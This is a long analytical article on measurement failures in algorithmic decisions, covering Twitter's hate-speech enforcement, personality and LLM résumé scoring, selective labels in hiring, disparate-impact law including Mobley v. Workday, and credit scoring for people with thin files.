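There is strong evidence that Twitter had a rule against hate speech and rarely enforced it. The comparison with scams is weaker evidence, because Twitter removed scams almost entirely by suspending accounts, and a scammer's account can look suspicious regardless of what is in a particular tweet. Adjusting for some signs of automation reduced the gap between scams and neutral tweets only slightly, to 27.5 points, but scams may be easier to detect than hate speech.

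The researchers also chose the open-source classifiers in August 2024, so some may not have been available when people posted the tweets. But Twitter had information about its users that outsiders lacked, which should have made its systems better. The cost estimates make it likely that Twitter could have done much more, but they do not explain why it didn't. Twitter may have been unable to identify hate speech reliably, or it may not have wanted to remove it.

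### Was hate speech too hard to identify?

The raters' agreement was only moderate, at 0.50 out of a possible 1. Among 423 of the hateful tweets, 169 had been called hateful by only one rater. Those 169 counted as hateful only after the raters discussed them or the first author reviewed them. Twitter's moderators could reasonably have judged some of them differently.

Ambiguity does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because Twitter removed the clearest cases about as often as the others. It removed 21.3 percent of the tweets that one rater had called hateful, 22.5 percent of those with two votes and 20.4 percent of those with three. These groups are too small to rule out a modest difference, and an earlier study did find one. According to the registration of a survey experiment, *Content moderation and welfare*, Twitter acted within a month on 3.6 percent of tweets that most raters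 called hateful and 9.1 percent of those that all raters did. Clarity seems to have helped a little, but Twitter still left up more than 90 percent of the clearest cases in that study.

The researchers also searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases calling for the killing of Jews, Muslims or Black people. Only five of the 90 matches were real calls to violence, so a filter that deleted every match would have been wrong 94 percent of the time. Automatic removal is therefore hard even for the most explicit language. But one moderator could have read all 90 matches in less than an hour. Poor measurement can explain why Twitter missed many borderline tweets, but it is a weak explanation for leaving up the obvious ones.

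### Did Twitter put free expression above its rule?

Twitter's managers may have thought that people should be allowed to post much of what the rule banned. In that case the company had a value disagreement with people who wanted the rule enforced, and the published policy hid it. We can distinguish this from an enforcement failure by asking whether Twitter would have removed the tweets if moderation had cost nothing. It would have if it was only saving money, but not if it put free expression first.

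Reports from outside groups come close to this test because Twitter did not have to find the posts itself. In spring 2022, organizations in the European Union reported 1,097 posts to Twitter that they considered illegal hate speech. Twitter removed 45.4 percent of them, while YouTube removed 90.4 percent of those reported to it, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). In *Twitter's Failure to Enforce Its Policy Against Antisemitism*, ADL, an American group that fights antisemitism, says it reported 225 tweets it considered blatantly antisemitic and Twitter removed only 11. If Twitter's staff read the rest and decided to keep them, a shortage of moderators cannot be the whole explanation. They may have applied a narrower rule than the published one or read the reports carelessly.

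Other evidence suggests that drawing a platform's attention to a post affected enforcement. ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) describes an experiment in which an economist reported a random half of 6,000 hateful tweets. Twitter acted more often against the users whose tweets had been reported. The European Commission also found that platforms removed posts 25.4 percentage points more often when reports came through channels reserved for trusted organizations. Some of those reports may have concerned clearer cases, but a commitment to free expression would not explain why removal rates depended on who reported a post.

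Free expression also doesn't explain why violent tweets stayed up about as often as other hateful ones. Many people who defend offensive speech would still remove threats, and the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people want platforms to restrict physical threats. Twitter had also broadened its rule in December 2021 to ban dehumanizing speech about gender and sexual orientation. It would be odd for a company to broaden a rule it had privately given up on, though writing a rule takes much less work than enforcing it.

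Twitter's policy also allowed it to show a tweet to fewer people instead of removing it. In the eight languages, non-violent hateful tweets got somewhat less early engagement than similar tweets, but violent ones did not. Limited resources seem to best explain the overall pattern, though Twitter may have left some of the reported tweets online because it applied a narrower rule in practice.

### Records that could identify the cause

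Twitter's internal records could separate the three explanations much better than removal rates can:

| Record | Hate speech was too hard to identify | Twitter withheld resources | Twitter put free expression first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own scores for hateful tweets it left up | Often no higher than for harmless tweets | High, but few people reviewed the tweets | High, with no instruction to remove them |
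| Moderators' decisions | Inconsistent, even with enough time | Missing or rushed | Consistent decisions to keep clear violations |
| Instructions to staff | Same as the public rule | Same as the public rule | Narrower than the public rule |
| Budget discussions | More moderators would have helped little | Managers refused to pay for more moderators | Managers did not want more removals |

The company could also give experienced moderators a sample of the tweets it left up, along with the public rule and plenty of time. If they agreed that most of the tweets broke the rule, the difficulty of judging them would be a poor explanation for leaving them up. The test would not show whether the company left them up to save money or to protect free expression, so the instructions and budget records would still matter.

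### The change of ownership

The tweets were posted about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in late October 2022. The check in February 2023 came after the sale, so the new owner's policies could have affected the results. Tonneau and colleagues think the old management was mostly responsible, because moderators usually act within weeks and the earlier team stayed for about the first month after the tweets were posted. They also found that none of the hateful tweets came from accounts known to have been reinstated after the sale.

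The new management publicly stated its preference for free expression. Stray (2026) writes in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* that within days of the sale, X stopped removing hateful content and began limiting its reach instead, though its definition of hate speech stayed mostly the same. Suspensions for hateful conduct fell from 104,565 in the second half of 2021 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024. Under this policy, a low removal rate is no longer good evidence of an enforcement failure. A better test is how many people see hateful posts, but X has published little data on this and no method that outsiders can check.

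X has since made narrower, voluntary commitments in Britain, which the communications regulator Ofcom announced on May 15, 2026. X agreed to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within an average of 24 hours after users report it through a special tool. *OfCom should state clearly that X is not upholding legal duties* (Katwala and Mohammad, 2026) criticizes the commitments as inadequate. *X Accused Of Failing To Remove Racist Abuse Despite New Ofcom Commitments* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reports that dozens of racist posts stayed up for more than 48 hours after people reported them. Those posts alone do not prove that X broke its promise, because an average allows some reviews to take longer, and X could have reviewed the posts and decided to keep them.

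## Personality scores that change with the résumé's file format

Outsiders lack the internal records needed to find out why Twitter left hate speech online, but some measurement failures are much easier to show from outside. An auditor can run the repetition test on a hiring tool by submitting the same applicant twice, changing only something irrelevant to the job. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial tools that infer personality from résumés or online profiles. Crystal often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text.

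Both tools score applicants on DiSC, a personality test that covers dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI gives each trait 0 to 10 points, while Crystal divides 100 points among the four. Humantic AI also scores the Big Five traits, which psychologists have studied much more. Employers can describe an ideal candidate and rank applicants by how closely they match. At the time, Crystal claimed that 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies used its products, but it did not say how many used them for hiring rather than another purpose such as sales.

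### One applicant, several versions

Ninety-four participants, with an average age of 26, supplied 89 résumés, 92 LinkedIn profiles and 32 Twitter accounts. The researchers ran these through the tools between November 2020 and September 2021. For each comparison, they used two sets of scores for the same people and tried to change only one thing between them.

For each trait, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets, which is 1 when they line up perfectly. They required at least 0.90. Nunnally and Bernstein, who wrote a standard text on psychological measurement, call that the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals and recommend 0.95. Even 0.90 leaves a lot of room for error. If the scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is r, the share of pairs of applicants who swap places between the two sets is

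1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. This comes to 14 percent at 0.90 and 10 percent at 0.95, so a tool that barely passed would reverse about one comparison in seven.

A correlation also misses a shift in everyone's scores. Suppose three applicants score 3, 5 and 7 from PDFs and 5, 7 and 9 from plain text. The correlation is perfect, but an employer who interviews everyone above 6 would see one applicant using the PDF scores and two using the plain-text scores. The researchers therefore also tested whether scores rose or fell overall by more than chance would explain. A tool failed a comparison if any trait failed either check, so Humantic AI, with nine traits to Crystal's four, had more chances to fail.

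| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Failed (PDF and plain text) | Passed (PDF and Word) |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | Failed |
| Source, such as LinkedIn instead of a résumé | Failed | Failed |
| Nothing, scored again at once | Passed | Passed |
| Nothing, scored again after 31 days | Passed | Failed |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | Failed | Failed |
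| Twitter account, 7 to 9 months later | Not applicable | Passed |

Crystal gave stable scores when it received the same text twice, even a month apart. An employer who checked the tool by uploading the same file twice would have found nothing wrong. Averaging repeated scores would not have helped, because the difference between formats would have remained. For steadiness and conscientiousness, the scores fell into separate clusters, and some applicants' scores moved from one cluster to another when the format changed.

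Humantic AI's scores were stable across file formats but changed when a résumé included a LinkedIn link. The researchers found that this happened because the tool used LinkedIn instead of the résumé when the résumé contained both a LinkedIn link and an email address. It also tied the profile to the email address and returned the same personality whenever that address appeared again. One participant had listed contact details for references, and the tool connected a reference's email address to the participant's LinkedIn profile.

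Some of these failures are weaker evidence than others. People edit their LinkedIn profiles over several months, and a profile may include things that a résumé leaves out, so the tools sometimes had different information. Vendors still invite the comparison by ranking applicants scored from different sources on one list. Humantic AI's result after 31 days is also unclear, because the paper's summary table marks a failure that doesn't appear in its text. Crystal's file-format result is stronger evidence because the words on the résumé were the same.

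Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined because they wanted to stay independent, which meant giving up possible access to the model and its data. They had no reason to think the company changed its tool in response, but they could not rule it out.

### An error on any view of merit

Employers and applicants can disagree about who deserves a job and still see that these scores are wrong. Let m be the score that an applicant ought to get, on whatever view of merit or personality someone holds. Each score the tool gives is m plus an error:

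s₁ = m + e₁ for the PDF

s₂ = m + e₂ for the plain text

Subtracting one from the other removes m:

s₁ − s₂ = e₁ − e₂

At least one of the errors must therefore be half the gap or more. If an applicant scores 70 for steadiness from a PDF and 50 from plain text, at least one of those scores is off by 10 or more, whatever the right score is. The full-knowledge test also indicates a measurement error, because nobody who knew everything about an applicant would want a different decision based on how the applicant saved the file.

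The argument requires the parties to agree that the format is irrelevant. An employer might reply that people who send PDFs are more careful, but Crystal accepted both formats and did not claim to score the choice between them. Wording is a harder case, because someone hiring an editor can reasonably count clumsy prose against an applicant, while someone hiring a welder probably shouldn't. An auditor who varies the wording should first ask the parties whether it matters for the job.

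Crystal's error can't be defended as a fair lottery, even if a lottery between two equally good applicants is fairer than a ranking based on trivial differences. A fair lottery gives both applicants the same odds, but Crystal's error depended on the file format one of them happened to use. Employers don't benefit from the error either. Stoyanovich (2023), who co-wrote the audit, told New York City officials that employers waste money on hiring tools that don't work and miss qualified candidates.

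The parties may still disagree about how much instability to accept. A company that uses the scores to think up interview questions can tolerate more instability than one that uses them to reject applicants.

### Language models that score applicants

Some newer hiring tools use general-purpose language models, which can give the same application different scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI models that rated résumés, ran each model three times. On a scale where 1 means the scores agreed perfectly, three models reached 0.90, most fell between 0.75 and 0.90, and two did poorly. Only two reached 0.90 on a measure of whether applicants stayed in the same order. Most of these models would have failed the standard that Rhea and colleagues applied.

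Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports an early 2026 test of two hiring tools on the market, Talenteria and Manatal. The rights group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and sent the same CV to each. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, so at least one of them was wrong by about 0.87 points or more. Manatal was more consistent. It gave eight of ten identical applicants for a technologist's job a 28 percent match, and the other two got different scores. In Talenteria's video interviews with an AI interviewer, the same scripted answers for the legal job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

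Privacy International then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the identical legal applicants scored below 6, and others scored 6 or higher. The tool left those two unsorted instead of rejecting them, apparently because of a separate fault, but an employer who applied the cutoff as intended would have rejected them.

Talenteria (2026) replied that its product supports recruiters and does not replace them. It also said it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5, updated its scoring and let recruiters override the match score. Manatal did not respond. The new model may score more consistently. The override will help less, because a recruiter who sees a single score of 5.5 cannot tell that another run might have produced a 7.

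Repeated runs cannot show what happens when the same qualifications arrive in a different form, as they did in Crystal's case. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested this with 102 invented applicants for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified applicants for each. They wrote every résumé in five versions: bullet points, padded text, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and the kind of jumbled layout software can produce when extracting text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts.

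Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of applicants for the same job. They counted a flip when moving both applicants from bullet points to another version changed which one was ahead, or made or broke a tie. These are four of the models, with a simple keyword matcher for comparison:

| System | Stronger applicant scored higher | Comparisons that flipped |
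|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matcher (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

The flip rates overstate the problem. In each occupation, three of the 15 possible pairs were applicants from the same tier, so a flip between them did not put a weaker applicant ahead. But even if all of those pairs had flipped every time, Llama-3.1-8B would still have flipped about 12 percent of the comparisons between applicants from different tiers. Some of the flips corrected a mistake. Others may have been random, which can't be ruled out because Chen and Xiao did not report how often the scores changed when the text stayed the same.

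Real hiring could also be less stable than the test, because real applicants choose their own formats, while the test always switched both applicants to the new version together. But the models are small and about two years old, so these rates are a poor guide to what the best current models would do.

One model, Qwen2.5-7B, also has separate results for each kind of change. The jumbled layout flipped 47.2 percent of comparisons, compared with 40.4 percent for polished prose, 38.0 percent for paragraphs and 25.2 percent for padding. An employer might defend marking an applicant down for padding, but it is hard to see how anyone could defend doing so because software scrambled the page.

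### Stable scores that measure the wrong thing

The keyword matcher rarely changed its answer, partly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the phrases it looked for, but it gave the stronger applicant a higher score less than half the time. When the auditors sent Humantic AI pages that were blank except for an email address it had already associated with a LinkedIn profile, it returned the same personality as before, which a consistency test would score as perfect.

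When a score's errors are purely random, a reliability of ρ limits its correlation with anything else to √ρ. A tool that just meets the 0.90 standard could therefore have a correlation with job performance anywhere from zero to about 0.95.

Crystal's *Personality API methodology* shows how a score could stay the same across file formats and still fail to measure personality. The company predicts DiSC types partly from job titles, counting work as a nanny toward steadiness and work as a waitress toward influence. A job title is the same in a PDF and in plain text. But every former nanny gets the same credit, so the title wouldn't help a family choosing among experienced nannies tell which of them is steady. Crystal says its predictions are about 85 percent accurate when compared with people's reports about themselves and their peers, but it doesn't explain what it counts as a correct prediction.

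A preference for certain wording can be consistent too. In the 2026 test, both Talenteria and Manatal gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description than to CVs written by people, even though one of the ChatGPT CVs had a placeholder where the degree should have been. Privacy International suspects keyword matching, and the generated CVs did borrow the job description's language.

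Stability can make a bad score more harmful. Fortune (2026) describes research on Pymetrics, a hiring assessment that many employers use. Someone who applies to two of these employers gets the same score twice, so an error in the score can hurt the applicant at both. With a noisy score, the applicant would at least have had another chance. In a simulation with 1,000 applicants, though, nobody failed the models for every position.

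Even an accurate personality score might be a bad way to choose employees. The DiSC website advises against using the test to screen applicants. A 1965 review of personality tests found little evidence that they predicted success at work, and later reviews agreed. More psychologists came to accept the Big Five in the 1990s, but Rhea and colleagues cite critics who still find its predictions of job performance "often disappointingly low."

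Humantic AI now advertises DiSC predictions to sales teams that want to know how to approach a buyer, and a wrong prediction may lose them a sale. Crystal has pitched "candidate personality fit" to human resources departments, which may turn someone down for a job because of a wrong score. To find out whether such a score predicts good work, an employer would have to compare it with people's later performance, which employers can see only for the people they hired.

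## Résumé screening when rejected applicants' outcomes are unknown

A screening model trained on an employer's past hires learns only from selective labels, meaning outcomes for the applicants the employer chose to hire. It can be wrong about a whole group of applicants, and the firm may never see the evidence needed to correct it.

Suppose a firm gets 1,000 applications a year, 800 from graduates of universities it knows well and 200 from graduates of other colleges. The firm doesn't know that 40 percent of the applicants from familiar universities would do the job well, compared with 50 percent of the others. Last year it hired 100 people from familiar universities, of whom 40 did well, and five from other colleges, of whom one did well. A model trained on these 105 people puts the chance of success at 40 percent for familiar universities and 20 percent for other colleges. If the firm follows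 the model, it hires nobody from the other colleges, so it learns nothing more about them and turns away 100 of them a year who would have done well. The firm's records show no sign of a problem, because about 40 percent of the people it hires succeed, as the model predicted.

The firm was only somewhat unlucky with its five hires. When half of a group would succeed, five hires include one success or none about 19 percent of the time. If four of the five had done well instead, the firm would have hired more people from the other colleges, and their results would have brought the estimate down. A model that learns only from hires therefore tends to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates.

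### A model that takes chances on unfamiliar applicants

One remedy is to choose some interviewees because the firm knows little about applicants like them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants after reading their résumés, without meeting them. The firm hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants and less than 5 percent of hires.

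The researchers trained two models on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each model then chose from the 39,947 later applications, filling as many interview places as the recruiters had. A supervised learning model, the type that most commercial hiring tools seem to use, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other model treated hiring as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to choose between the machine with the best record and machines that might turn out to be better. It scored each applicant by

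score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

where the uncertainty is larger for people whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. Of two applicants with the same predicted chance, this exploring model prefers the one it has less evidence about. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, so a group that keeps doing badly in interviews loses its advantage.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share the firm would hire | Black or Hispanic share |
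|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire. The supervised model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring model more than doubled that share. The five-point difference in hiring between the two models could be due to chance.

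The exploring model had no explicit goal of increasing diversity, but its inputs included race, ethnicity and gender, so belonging to a small group could raise an applicant's bonus. When the researchers removed those inputs, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. They also gave the supervised model a quota that matched the applicant pool, and its estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10 percent. This was probably because the model had to pick a fixed number of people from each group in every batch of 100 applicants, even when a batch had few strong candidates from one group and many from another.

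The study is a weaker test of exploration than it appears. The researchers used old records, so they could update a model only with the results of applicants the recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring model chose 50 theater majors and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the model could learn from only those five. The researchers saw no sign that either model learned anything during the 16 months. The results therefore show whom an exploring model would choose at the start, but little about how much a firm would gain from what the model learned later.

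### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The 10 percent figure for recruiters comes from observed outcomes, but the figures for the models are estimates because most of the applicants the models selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues handled the missing outcomes in three ways.

The researchers started with applicants who had been interviewed. They built another model to imitate the recruiters, and selected the quarter of interviewees that each model ranked highest. The firm had hired 17.8 percent of those selected only by the supervised model, and 6.8 percent of those selected only by the imitation model. The same comparison between the exploring model and the imitation model gave 20.3 and 6.5 percent. But these comparisons don't count the bad applicants whom recruiters had screened out before the interviews.

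To include the rejected applicants, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees of a kind that recruiters seldom chose. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with certain characteristics, each one they interviewed stood for 20. The estimated share of a model's choices that the firm would hire is

(1/N) × Σ hired / p(x)

where N is the number of applicants the model chose, p(x) is the chance that recruiters would interview someone with characteristics x, and "hired" is 1 or 0. The sum covers only the people whom both the model and the recruiters chose. This produced the 32 and 27 percent in the table.

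The method works only if interviewees resemble the rejected applicants who look the same in the data. If the five theater majors were the best of the 50, the estimate would be too high for the other 45. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely because the recruiters had little information that the models lacked. The firm's software had already standardized the applications, although recruiters could see a university's name and the models were given only its rank.

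The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, applicants who passed a strict recruiter's screen should have been hired more often than those who passed a lenient one's. They weren't, which supports the weighting method.

The researchers then used the same random assignment to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The firm hired an estimated 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3 percent of those with low scores. That difference is in the expected direction, but with standard errors of 2.6 and 1.2 points, it could easily be chance. The evidence that the models chose better than the recruiters is fairly good, but the size of their advantage is less certain than it appears in the table.

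### What counts as a good hire

All of these results measure an applicant's quality by the firm's decision to hire them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' biases could affect that decision. If so, a model might get better at finding people whom biased managers like. They present the results as a test of whether a model can serve the firm's preferences, whatever those are.

Even a small change in the outcome the models predicted changed who was selected for an interview. A hire requires the applicant to accept the job, so the researchers also trained models to predict job offers, whether or not applicants accepted them. With this change, Black and Hispanic applicants fell from 24 to about 15 percent of the exploring model's selections, and from about 4 percent to less than 2 percent of the supervised model's.

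Later performance ratings were also available for 180 of the people hired, and promotion records for 233. People who resembled the recruiters' usual choices were less likely to get a top rating. When the exploring model had learned from hires, its scores predicted promotions but not ratings. When it had learned from offers, its scores predicted ratings weakly and did not predict promotions. The samples are small and leave out everyone the firm rejected, but the results give some reason to doubt that ratings and promotions measure the same thing.

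An invented example shows how much the definition can matter. Suppose a company has two sales jobs and could know in advance how each of four applicants would turn out:

| Applicant | Manager's rating (out of 5) | Months before leaving | Sales per year | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 4.8 | 12 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Dev | 4.1 | 36 | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Erin | 3.2 | 60 | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
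| Farid | 3.5 | 18 | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |

Hiring by performance ratings would select Carla and Dev, hiring by length of stay would select Dev and Erin, and hiring by yearly sales would select Carla and Farid. A model trained on any one of these outcomes could predict it perfectly and still reject someone whom a model trained on another outcome would select.

Some of this is a measurement problem. If everyone at the company wants each hire to bring in as much revenue as possible before leaving, yearly sales is a poor proxy, and using total sales instead would correct it and lead the company to choose Dev and Erin. But if one manager wants revenue this year and another wants a team that stays together, they disagree about values, and they can't use the table to decide who is right.

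Each outcome also has its own errors. Ratings depend on the manager, and Li and colleagues cite research in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential. Sales depend on the territory a person gets. Length of stay depends partly on how the company treats people, so a model trained on it could learn to reject applicants from groups that the company has driven out.

### Predictive accuracy and diversity

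Personnel psychologists have long debated the conflict between choosing the applicants with the best predicted performance and hiring a diverse workforce. Reasoning tests, the usual example, predict performance to some extent in many jobs, but Black and Hispanic applicants in the United States score lower on average than white applicants. The gap in test scores tends to be larger than the gap in later job performance.

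A simple model explains why that matters. Let T be a test score and P be performance, both measured in standard deviations within a group, and suppose that

P = ρT + other influences

where ρ is the correlation between them and the other influences average the same in every group. The gap between two groups in performance is then ρ times their gap on the test. If the test gap is 1 and ρ is 0.3, the performance gap is only 0.3.

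Suppose test scores (T) and performance (P) both follow bell curves. A test cutoff that passes 30 percent of the higher-scoring group would pass 6.4 percent of the lower-scoring group. If the employer could measure performance directly and still selected 30 percent of the higher-scoring group, it would select 20.5 percent of the lower-scoring group. A better test could therefore raise the lower-scoring group's pass rate from 6.4 percent to as much as 20.5 percent. Employers can achieve part of that increase by adding work samples or structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions.

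A perfect test would still leave the difference between 20.5 and 30 percent. If that difference comes from biased performance ratings, it is a measurement failure too, and a better record of performance would shrink it. If it reflects real differences, perhaps because some applicants went to worse schools, people who accept all the facts can still disagree about what to do. One employer might give up some predicted performance for a more diverse staff, another might pay for training, and a third might think it should do neither.

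The recruiters whom Li and colleagues studied did not yet have to choose between better hiring and more diversity, since the exploring model improved both. But the firm could face that choice when deciding between the two models. If the supervised model's five-point lead in hiring is real, the firm has to decide whether the exploring model's 20 extra points of Black and Hispanic representation are worth giving up that lead.

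### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

American employment law deals with part of this conflict through disparate-impact claims. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex among other traits, the applicant must first show that a particular hiring practice burdens a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative and showing that the employer refuses to adopt it.

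Age claims fall under a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which is easier on employers because they can defend a practice by showing that it rested on a reasonable factor other than age. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but applicants can still sue.

A common rule of thumb for the size of the disadvantage is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. These are the interview rates implied by the figures in *Hiring as Exploration*, with Black and Hispanic applicants combined:

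| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Lowest rate ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 4.0% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 0.60 |
| Supervised model | 1.8% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 0.22 |
| Exploring model | 10.4% | 6.6% | 4.2% | 0.40 |
| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender | 6.0% | 4.5% | 6.2% | 0.73 |

All four fall below 0.8, but they disadvantage different groups. The exploring model would have interviewed Asian applicants at less than half the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants. Its use of race as an input could also lead to a claim of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected trait.

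The four-fifths rule can't identify the cause of a gap in selection rates. A ratio of 0.6 might come from a bad test, from a good test of skills that the groups have had unequal chances to learn, or, with few applicants, from chance. Courts therefore also consider whether chance could explain the gap. The four-fifths threshold is a judgment about how large a gap should raise suspicion.

Measurement matters most when the employer defends the practice as job-related. A score that does not predict how well people do the work is hard to defend on any view of merit. But the employer also has to say what the work requires, and people may disagree about whether a sales job requires someone who will stay for five years. The search for an alternative practice resembles the replacement test, and it also arises in lending. The parties can prefer an alternative that predicts performance just as well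 with a smaller gap without resolving their disagreement about values, but if it predicts slightly worse, someone has to decide how much accuracy the employer should give up.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California could test how these steps apply to AI hiring tools. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He says he was rejected every time. The plaintiffs say that Workday's AI tools have a disparate impact by race, sex, age and disability. Workday replies that the tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject. Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate,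 Seek Class Action* (2026).

In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a collective. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits the collective to people whose applications Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. The AI must also have rejected them automatically or passed the result to the employer. Lin did not decide whether the tools discriminate, because at that stage the plaintiffs needed little more than a plausible claim. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Workday failed to get an immediate appeal of a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action.

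Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those people "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It also says that two companies built the three tools in dispute, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contain no ages. The court has made no finding on these arguments. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

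For now, the parties have a factual disagreement about whether the tools scored these applicants and whether older people did worse as a result. Workday's records may settle some of it. According to the 2025 order, the company said it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's score from its Candidate Skills Match tool. That tool compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. The court also suggested using graduation years where ages were missing.

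Mobley's rejections are weak evidence by themselves. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, about 1.1 percent of applications led to an offer. If every application had that chance, about one in three people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers made more than 27 million offers through Workday in 2024 on more than 356 million applications, or about 7.6 percent. At that rate, only about one in 2,700 would get no offers. Both rates may be wrong for the jobs Mobley wanted.

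Workday makes a similar argument in the other direction. It says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Since most applications fail anyway, applicants would report these outcomes from both groups of employers even if the tools made rejection more likely for older people. A useful comparison would need the rates at which employers rejected older and younger applicants for similar jobs, with and without the tools.

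If the records did show lower scores for older applicants, the cause would still be open. Measurement failure would mean that older applicants got lower scores than younger ones who would have done the job equally well:

E[score | performance, 40 or over] < E[score | performance, under 40]

This could happen if, as the plaintiffs allege in their complaint, some of the algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees. Workday disputes this. Such training would create the same selective-labels problem that the firm had when it stopped hiring from unfamiliar colleges. Candidate Skills Match could fail for a different reason, for example by missing a skill that an experienced applicant describes in older terms.

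Testing for measurement failure requires some evidence about people with low scores. Employers that ignored the scores may have hired enough low scorers to compare their work with that of other hires. Assessors who do not know applicants' ages could also give a work test to a random sample of applicants. If older applicants did as well on the test as younger ones but had lower scores from the screening tool, that would suggest the tool is a bad measure. An auditor could also submit the same application with and without a graduation year, after checking that the tool gives stable scores to identical applications, which some personality tools do not.

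One sign of a value disagreement would be that the scores predict performance equally well at every age but the parties still object to what counts as performance. According to HR Dive (2026), the plaintiffs allege in an amended complaint from March 2026 that the tools used interruptions in employment and medical leave as data. If such gaps don't predict how someone will work, they are a bad proxy and everyone has a reason to drop them. If they do predict future absences, an employer might want to count them, while an applicant who took time off for treatment might think the employer shouldn't. Giving both sides descriptions of applicants with known skills and absences would show whether they still choose different people.

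Employers' settings could also explain a gap. The US District Court for the Northern District of California said that if an employer picks all the criteria itself, Workday is like a spreadsheet the employer uses to sort applicants by age. Records of those settings would help show whose aims the tools were serving. If an employer had chosen to put recent graduates first, a more accurate score would only help it do so.

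## Credit scores for people with short credit histories

Lenders, like employers, rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. They also judge many applicants with little borrowing history. Scores for these applicants are less accurate, which can lead to unequal treatment even if the score is not biased against anyone.

A credit score is meant to measure creditworthiness. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) explains that American scores use a proxy for it, the risk that someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The scores rank people by that risk, using only their credit reports. Payment history reportedly explains about 35 percent of the variation in scores, amounts owed 30 percent, and the length of the credit history 15 percent.

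FICO, one of the two main credit scores, requires an account at least six months old. According to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), about 7 million American adults have no credit record, and another 25 million have too little on file for a conventional score. Many others have a score based on only a few accounts or a few years of history. Researchers also call these thin files.

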